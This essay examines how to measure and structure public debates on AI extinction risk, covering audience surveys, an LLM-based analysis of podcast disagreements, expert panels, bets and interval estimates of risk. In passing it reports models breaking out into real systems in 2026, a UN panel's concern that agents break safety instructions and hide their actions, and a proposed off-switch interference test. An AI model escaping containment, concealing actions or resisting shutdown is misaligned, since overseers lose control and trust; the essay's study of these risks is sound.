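This exaggerates the evidence somewhat, because they chose 29/35 after seeing the result. Even so, something other than chance pushed people upwards. We can't tell from the calculation whether that was a good argument, a good speaker or a wish to please him.

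### What the Harvard figures leave out

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book, and most of them were already worried about AI. Before the talk, their median estimate of the risk was about 50%, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI researchers had given an estimate of 5% to a similar question in 2023, and the share who agreed about the priority was 70% among American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who were less worried, or who didn't attend, might have reacted differently to the talk.

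Soares was the evening's only advocate, and he co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin, his co-author on the study, moderated. Both had an interest in the event's success, though that doesn't make the figures wrong. The survey was anonymous, but listeners may still have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard.

The broad bands make individual changes hard to measure. A move from 59% to 61% counts as 20 points, while a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change. Kestin and Soares summarise the result as a rise in the median "from 50% to 70%", but those figures are the midpoints of the two bands. The mean rose by just over six points.

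To answer the question, people also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers are higher than many people's overall P(doom). Suppose someone puts the risk at 70% if nobody intervenes and 10% if governments do, and considers both equally likely. Their overall estimate is 40%, but their answer would be 70%.

### Persuasion and accuracy

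Even a perfect measurement of the shift would not show that the audience's new estimates were closer to the truth. A skilled sceptic might have lowered the same people's estimates by six points, and the two shifts can't both be improvements. Listeners also know beforehand that a speaker who co-wrote "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" will make a strong case for the danger, and they can allow for that. Those who do should not become more worried on average, unless they had underestimated how strong the case would be.

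Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as newcomers. Afterwards, their estimates were lower than the newcomers'. An hour with one advocate therefore moved the newcomers away from the people in the room who had studied the subject longest. The newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. It may be, but people also feel more certain after hearing a persuasive argument that is wrong.

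A newer study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after they read about AI. The 97 who read articles about catastrophic dangers came to see AI's effect on society more negatively and lost confidence in safety testing. The study was inconclusive on whether the articles changed their views about people losing control of AI.

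Hou and colleagues didn't compare these changes with changes in people who read neutral articles. This matters most for safety testing, because they asked different questions about it before and after the reading. People might have given gloomier answers to the second set whatever they had read.

Their main experiment did have a comparison, and it bears on Mitchell's view that people fear AI partly because they see it as human. Participants read neutral articles that described AI either in human terms, such as "how they think", or in technical language. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions, including their fear of losing control, though years of reading such descriptions could still have a cumulative effect.

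### A better test

To find out what a debate does to its audience, organisers would have to assign people at random to different events. One group could hear a pessimist, another an optimist, and a third both, in random order. A fourth could hear a talk on an unrelated topic, which would show how much people's answers change just from answering the same questions twice. If the changes in individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, each group would need about 100 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference in average change between two groups.

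Someone other than the speakers should survey the audience, let people give exact percentages, and ask about the risk both with and without government intervention. They should repeat the survey some months later, since nobody knows whether the Harvard audience still held its new views a week after the talk.

To measure accuracy, the organisers could also ask each group to forecast whether certain events will happen within a year, such as an AI company reporting that a model resisted being shut down outside a scripted test. If people who had heard both sides made better forecasts than people who had heard a talk on something else, they would have learned something about AI from the debate, but the result wouldn't show whose estimate of the risk of extinction was right.

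## Where the reasoning of the two sides parts, and how exchanges could be organised

A vote or survey can show how far a debate moves its audience, but not which step of the argument divides the speakers. In *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, who work at business schools, looked for that step in the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests have included LeCun, Yudkowsky and Andreessen. The September 2026 revision covers nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026.

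### Taking the arguments apart

Koçak and colleagues had language models summarise each guest's views on AI's risks and effects, then divide them into conclusions and the premises that support them. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into five kinds:

- Factual: what is or was true, such as "security systems have holes".
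- Forecast: what will happen, such as "superintelligence will emerge gradually".
- Causal: what leads to what, such as "an AI assistant will block manipulation by other AIs, as a spam filter blocks junk mail".
- Definitional: what a word covers, such as "a claim nobody can test is not science".
- Evaluative: what is good or bad, such as "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof".

About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise the guest never stated. The models supplied these premises on the assumption that the guest was trying to be consistent.

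Optimists and pessimists about existential risk usually reach conclusions that contradict each other. The models found 87 optimistic conclusions on the topic, 106 pessimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, and leaving out pairs from the same guest, gives 9,182 pairs. A pair counted as a real conflict only if nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. On existential risk, 82% of pairs conflicted, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships.

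For each conflicting pair, the models listed the premises that clashed and looked for root disagreements, which are those that don't depend on any other. If two people disagree about whether to take an umbrella only because they disagree about whether it will rain, the disagreement about rain is the root.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One pair is LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argued on the podcast that people can manage AI's dangers through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, just as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven clashes between their arguments and classed three of these as roots.

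| Kind of root | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | AI will keep improving, eventually modify itself, and meet malicious people |
| Causal | If some AIs go rogue, people can use good ones against them | An existential failure leaves no second chance |
| Factual | Countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs | An existential failure leaves no second chance |

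According to the models, the other four clashes all depend on the forecast. One is about whether making AI safe is more like improving jet engines, as LeCun also argued in Toronto, or like building a perpetual motion machine. Both men consider extinction unacceptable, so neither argument depends on caring less about it.

This is a clearer summary than most listeners could produce from two long interviews, but parts of it are doubtful. Two of the rows give Yampolskiy the same premise, so they may be one disagreement. The two forecasts are also compatible, because AI could improve gradually and eventually modify itself. Even if Yampolskiy agreed with LeCun about the pace, he could still maintain that no test gives complete certainty, so their disagreement over testing doesn't seem to depend on the forecast.

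The two men also set different standards. Yampolskiy asks for software that runs without a single bug for a hundred years or more, while LeCun asks only for manageable risk. If the chance of a fatal failure were 0.1% a year, LeCun might call that manageable, but the cumulative chance would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Before they argue about jet engines, they would need to agree on how much risk they are discussing and over what period.

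The disagreement between Andreessen and Yudkowsky rests on two questions, whether the argument for the danger can be tested at all and whether it contradicts itself. Events have partly answered the first. Yudkowsky had described an AI that finds security holes and uses them to reach the internet, and in 2026 several models broke out into real systems. The later steps in his argument, in which the AI improves itself unobserved and then kills everyone, remain untested.

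### Causes and forecasts

Some kinds of premise are much more common than others, so Koçak and colleagues compared each kind's share of the roots with its share of all the premises in the same arguments. If people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, the two columns would match. The figure in the definitional row is 100% minus the other rows.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements on existential risk | Share of premises |
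|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | 4.1% | 5.5% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements concern causes or forecasts. Facts are the most common kind of premise, but speakers disagree about them only half as often as their number would suggest. Facts and values together still account for three in ten root disagreements.

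The pessimists' most common account of how AI causes harm, given by 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals with no place for people. The optimists' most common reply is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Their second most common is that designers won't give AI the drives that evolution gave animals. Across all AI topics, pessimistic conclusions depended on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. So, at least on this podcast, Pinker's complaint that pessimists pile one assumption on another applies nearly as well to optimists.

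The method isn't biased towards finding disputes about causes and forecasts on every topic. On AI companions, it also showed disagreement about what counts as a real relationship and how much such a relationship is worth, though the sample was too small to be sure that this pattern differs from chance.

The study is limited to the guests of one podcast, who never answered each other directly. It may pair an optimist who spoke in 2018 with a pessimist who spoke in 2026, after AI had changed greatly. Its thousands of pairs reuse fewer than 200 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this repetition in their statistics and still found an excess of causal and forecast disagreements.

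Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they didn't check how the models classified the disagreements. They had also used the same 30 summaries to check an earlier version, so the result may not show how well the method works on new material.

Values may matter more than the table suggests, because speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated and the models had to infer them. People who all dread extinction may still accept different amounts of risk, and Bengio suspected this was true of LeCun and Russell. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration also traced the dispute mainly to different expectations about how the world works, which makes it somewhat less likely that the models missed a moral conflict.

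If the result is right, it suggests that future exchanges should treat different kinds of disagreement differently. Experiments can test some claims about causes, and forecasts can be checked against what happens. Careful writing can clear up disagreements about definitions, but few of the disagreements about extinction are of that kind. Disagreements about values call for negotiation.

### Expert panels in 2009 and 2026

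An expert panel can establish what specialists think and which facts they agree on. Its members deliberate for months and then publish a text they can broadly accept. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. After several months of emails and calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

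Horvitz and Selman (2009) report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. One of its three groups suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The interim report contains hardly any of the reasoning behind these views. Some members did want research to define an intelligence explosion and work out how likely it was. The panel also warned that malware might one day use AI to study its victims and act in secret, although the chairs knew of no such case at the time.

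Bart Selman, the other chair of the AAAI panel, recalls in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed alarmist. Five years later, he writes, many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because of progress in computer vision. This illustrates the main objection to panels, which is that they report a field's current opinion, and that can be wrong or soon out of date. The panel also judged a view that came mostly from people who weren't on it. But it had a lasting result. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-running project of that name back to the panel.

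Governments have since created larger official bodies. Thirty countries commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit in 2023, and 96 experts published the first edition in January 2025, according to the report's page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The central finding of the latest edition, published on 3 February 2026, is that AI's abilities are advancing faster than the safeguards, according to the website Dear Hueman (2026).

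The United Nations set up its own scientific panel in August 2025, with 40 members from every region. The panel's task is to record where scientists agree and disagree, without telling governments what to do. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI. Members broadly agree with the report but don't have to endorse every point.

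The panel's latest output, announced on 21 September in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is a brief about the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The panel's immediate explanation is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, which is close to LeCun's view. Its graver concern is that current training can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. This is a fair way to describe weak evidence, but it leaves out how likely the members think such a loss is.

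The main objection to official panels concerns politics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that governments need scientific advice that takes account of political realities, but scientists must be free from political influence to be credible. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's attempt at neutrality is itself political. Its definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, which makes it harder to hold them responsible.

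Bengio, one of the best-known pessimists, leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent, and a sceptic can easily dismiss both. The UN panel could reduce this problem by publishing each member's estimate of the risk anonymously, so that readers could see the range of opinion that a consensus text leaves out.

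### Essays printed with a reply

A book can include people a panel would leave out. In 2010 Amnon Eden and his co-editors asked experts with opposing views to write essays on the singularity for the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, then invited known critics to write a short rebuttal to each one. Eden considers the rebuttals crucial to the book's value.

The book includes the AAAI panel's interim report, Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012), followed by two replies. The engineer Itamar Arel thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might come from ideas inspired by the brain, such as deep learning, and warned that dismissing human-level AI could prove a mistake "of epic proportions". Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the singularity, mostly listed points on which he agreed with the panel. Printing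 the replies with the report gave readers a good objection that the report lacked, and showed that Vinge, a supposed opponent, disagreed with the panel less than they might have expected.

This format is best at clarifying what people mean. Eden concluded that writers were using "singularity" to mean either the arrival of superintelligent machines or the technological enhancement of human minds. People tended to fear the first and welcome the second, so the two sides could argue about "the singularity" for years without discussing the same thing.

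The main objection is that one reply rarely settles anything, because the author doesn't have to answer it and nobody has to make a prediction. After years of work on the subject, Eden wrote in 2016 that the debate had "barely begun". He left open, among other questions, whether anyone could prove that AI was becoming more intelligent, since critics saw each advance as a minor application of existing technology. Models that solve famous mathematical problems have since done more to answer that question than more essays could have.

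### Experiments, indicators and bets

Disagreements about causes are the most common kind, which is a reason to design experiments together. In an adversarial collaboration, LeCun and Yudkowsky could look for an experiment whose result they predict differently. They might train a model on long tasks and test whether it interferes with its off switch when nothing in its instructions mentions survival. A team that both trust would run the experiment, and whoever predicted wrongly would concede in public. Writing the predictions down beforehand matters because the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts often remember having given higher odds to an event than they did.

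Such an experiment could settle how one kind of training affects the models tested, but the loser could fairly object that it doesn't settle what a superintelligence would do. The main objection is practical, though. Prominent sceptics have little reason to spend months on a danger they consider imaginary, and LeCun couldn't speak for Melanie Mitchell, whose reasons for scepticism differ from his. Even willing opponents may find little to test, as happened with the 2025 joint essay.

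Agreed indicators need less cooperation. Each side says in advance which events would change its estimate and by how much, and then both wait. Betting on an indicator discourages either side from reinterpreting its prediction afterwards. This method suits forecasts, which are about a quarter of the roots of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute mostly tested events one at a time, and a list of indicators might do more to bring the sides together.

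Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried person puts it at 25%. They agree on five independent signs of danger, each twice as likely to appear if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If all five appear, each person multiplies their odds by 2⁵ = 32. For simplicity, suppose each missing sign halves their odds.

| | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
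| Now | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| All five signs appear | 3.1% | 91.4% | 88.3 |
| None appears | 0.003% | 1.0% | 1.0 |

The two treat the evidence identically, but bad news first moves their views much further apart. The gap starts to close only when the evidence is strong enough to alarm the sceptic too. If no sign appears, they soon nearly agree. An optimist should therefore be especially keen on a list like this, since it is the quickest way to reassure the other side if the optimist is right.

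The main objection to a list of indicators is that the two sides may disagree about what an event means, as participants in the 2023 collaboration did about rapid economic growth. The list is useless unless they agree in advance which side's view each indicator would support.

### Two numbers instead of one

People can also misunderstand each other when they give a P(doom), because a single number doesn't show how much they know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown's CSET, proposes giving a lower and an upper figure as well. Its example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

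At least one side has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. At most four sides could have one, so the probability could be as high as 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of the sides you have seen that have a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures your ignorance. If you had seen every side, all three figures would be the same.

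For AI, an expert would divide 100% between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Belief is the share assigned to evidence for catastrophe, and plausibility is that share plus ignorance. The single probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against it. Lohn uses invented figures to show how the two groups from the 2023 collaboration could have found the case for catastrophe equally strong.

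| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Single probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

On these figures, the groups' probabilities differ by a factor of 250 only because the sceptics have much more evidence against catastrophe, so examining that evidence would be the best way to make progress. But nobody asked the participants for such figures, and Lohn thinks they probably differed about the evidence for catastrophe as well. To find out, he wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is.

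How an official should combine experts' opinions could depend greatly on whether the rest of each expert's answer reflects ignorance or evidence against catastrophe. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives only about 4%, because both experts mostly agree that it won't happen.

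The two figures may not be strict limits on a probability when they combine the judgements of conflicting experts, and different rules for combining them give different results. Experts may also be no better at judging their ignorance than at judging the odds. In the concerned group's row, the 25% rests on a tiny amount of evidence and would change drastically with a little more. A range from 0.05% to 99.85% reflects this but gives an official little guidance. The extra questions take little effort and are worth asking, but they are more useful for finding out why experts disagree than for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

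### The case against more dialogue

Discussion can become a reason to postpone decisions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an evidence dilemma, in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, the same year the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" at the launch of the preliminary report, according to UN News (2026).

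The danger of delay, though, comes from waiting for the two sides to agree, since the talks themselves take little time. At the median rates of 80 and 31 hours per person, the 2023 collaboration would have taken its 22 participants about 1,200 hours in total, less than one person's working year. Governments can regulate AI while the experts are still debating.

Dialogue can also make a weak view look stronger than it is, because presenting two sides together suggests that the evidence is evenly balanced. That is a good reason for organisers to say how common each view is among specialists, but not to exclude anyone, since experts can be wrong about which view is weak. For example, leading researchers in 2009 wanted to reassure the public about loss of control, but an official scientific panel in 2026 treats it as a serious possibility.

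Finally, public argument may harden positions. Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements about causes and forecasts could turn into conflicts of identity, which evidence would do little to resolve. The letters between Pinker and Alexander show how quickly a dispute about forecasts can become personal. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's long private exchange, the two groups' estimates moved slightly closer, with no sign that talking hardened their positions. The difference may be due to the privacy, the moderators or the participants, but nobody has compared their effects.

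### Agreeing on what to do

Perhaps the two sides don't need to agree on the odds. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Seth Baum (2016) addressed a related quarrel between people who worried about superintelligence and people who thought existing AI deserved the attention. He argued that it would help with both concerns if AI researchers aimed to benefit society instead of pursuing technology for its own sake, if they did more work on safety, and if governments developed the expertise to make good policy.

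His example of shared safety research is the problem of side effects, where a machine built for one purpose does harm that its designers didn't intend. Today, a military drone that targets terrorists might also kill civilians. In the future, a superintelligence that trades shares might attack anyone who gets in its way. One solution may not work for both, because *AI 2027* predicts that methods that control today's systems will fail on much more capable ones.

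The joint essay of 2025 supports Baum, since it shows people with opposed forecasts agreeing on audits, transparency and protection for whistleblowers. The cost of a measure limits how far such agreement can extend. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, that is a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, so the measure is worth taking if it costs less than a fortieth of the harm from a catastrophe. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, it must cost less than a ten-thousandth of that harm.

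Even that stricter limit easily allows audits and incident reports, because a tenth of a 0.1% risk of eight billion deaths is 800,000 lives on average. The odds matter much more for a long worldwide pause, which could also cause deaths by delaying new medicines. If the delay led to ten million deaths, the worried person would still support the pause and the sceptic would not.
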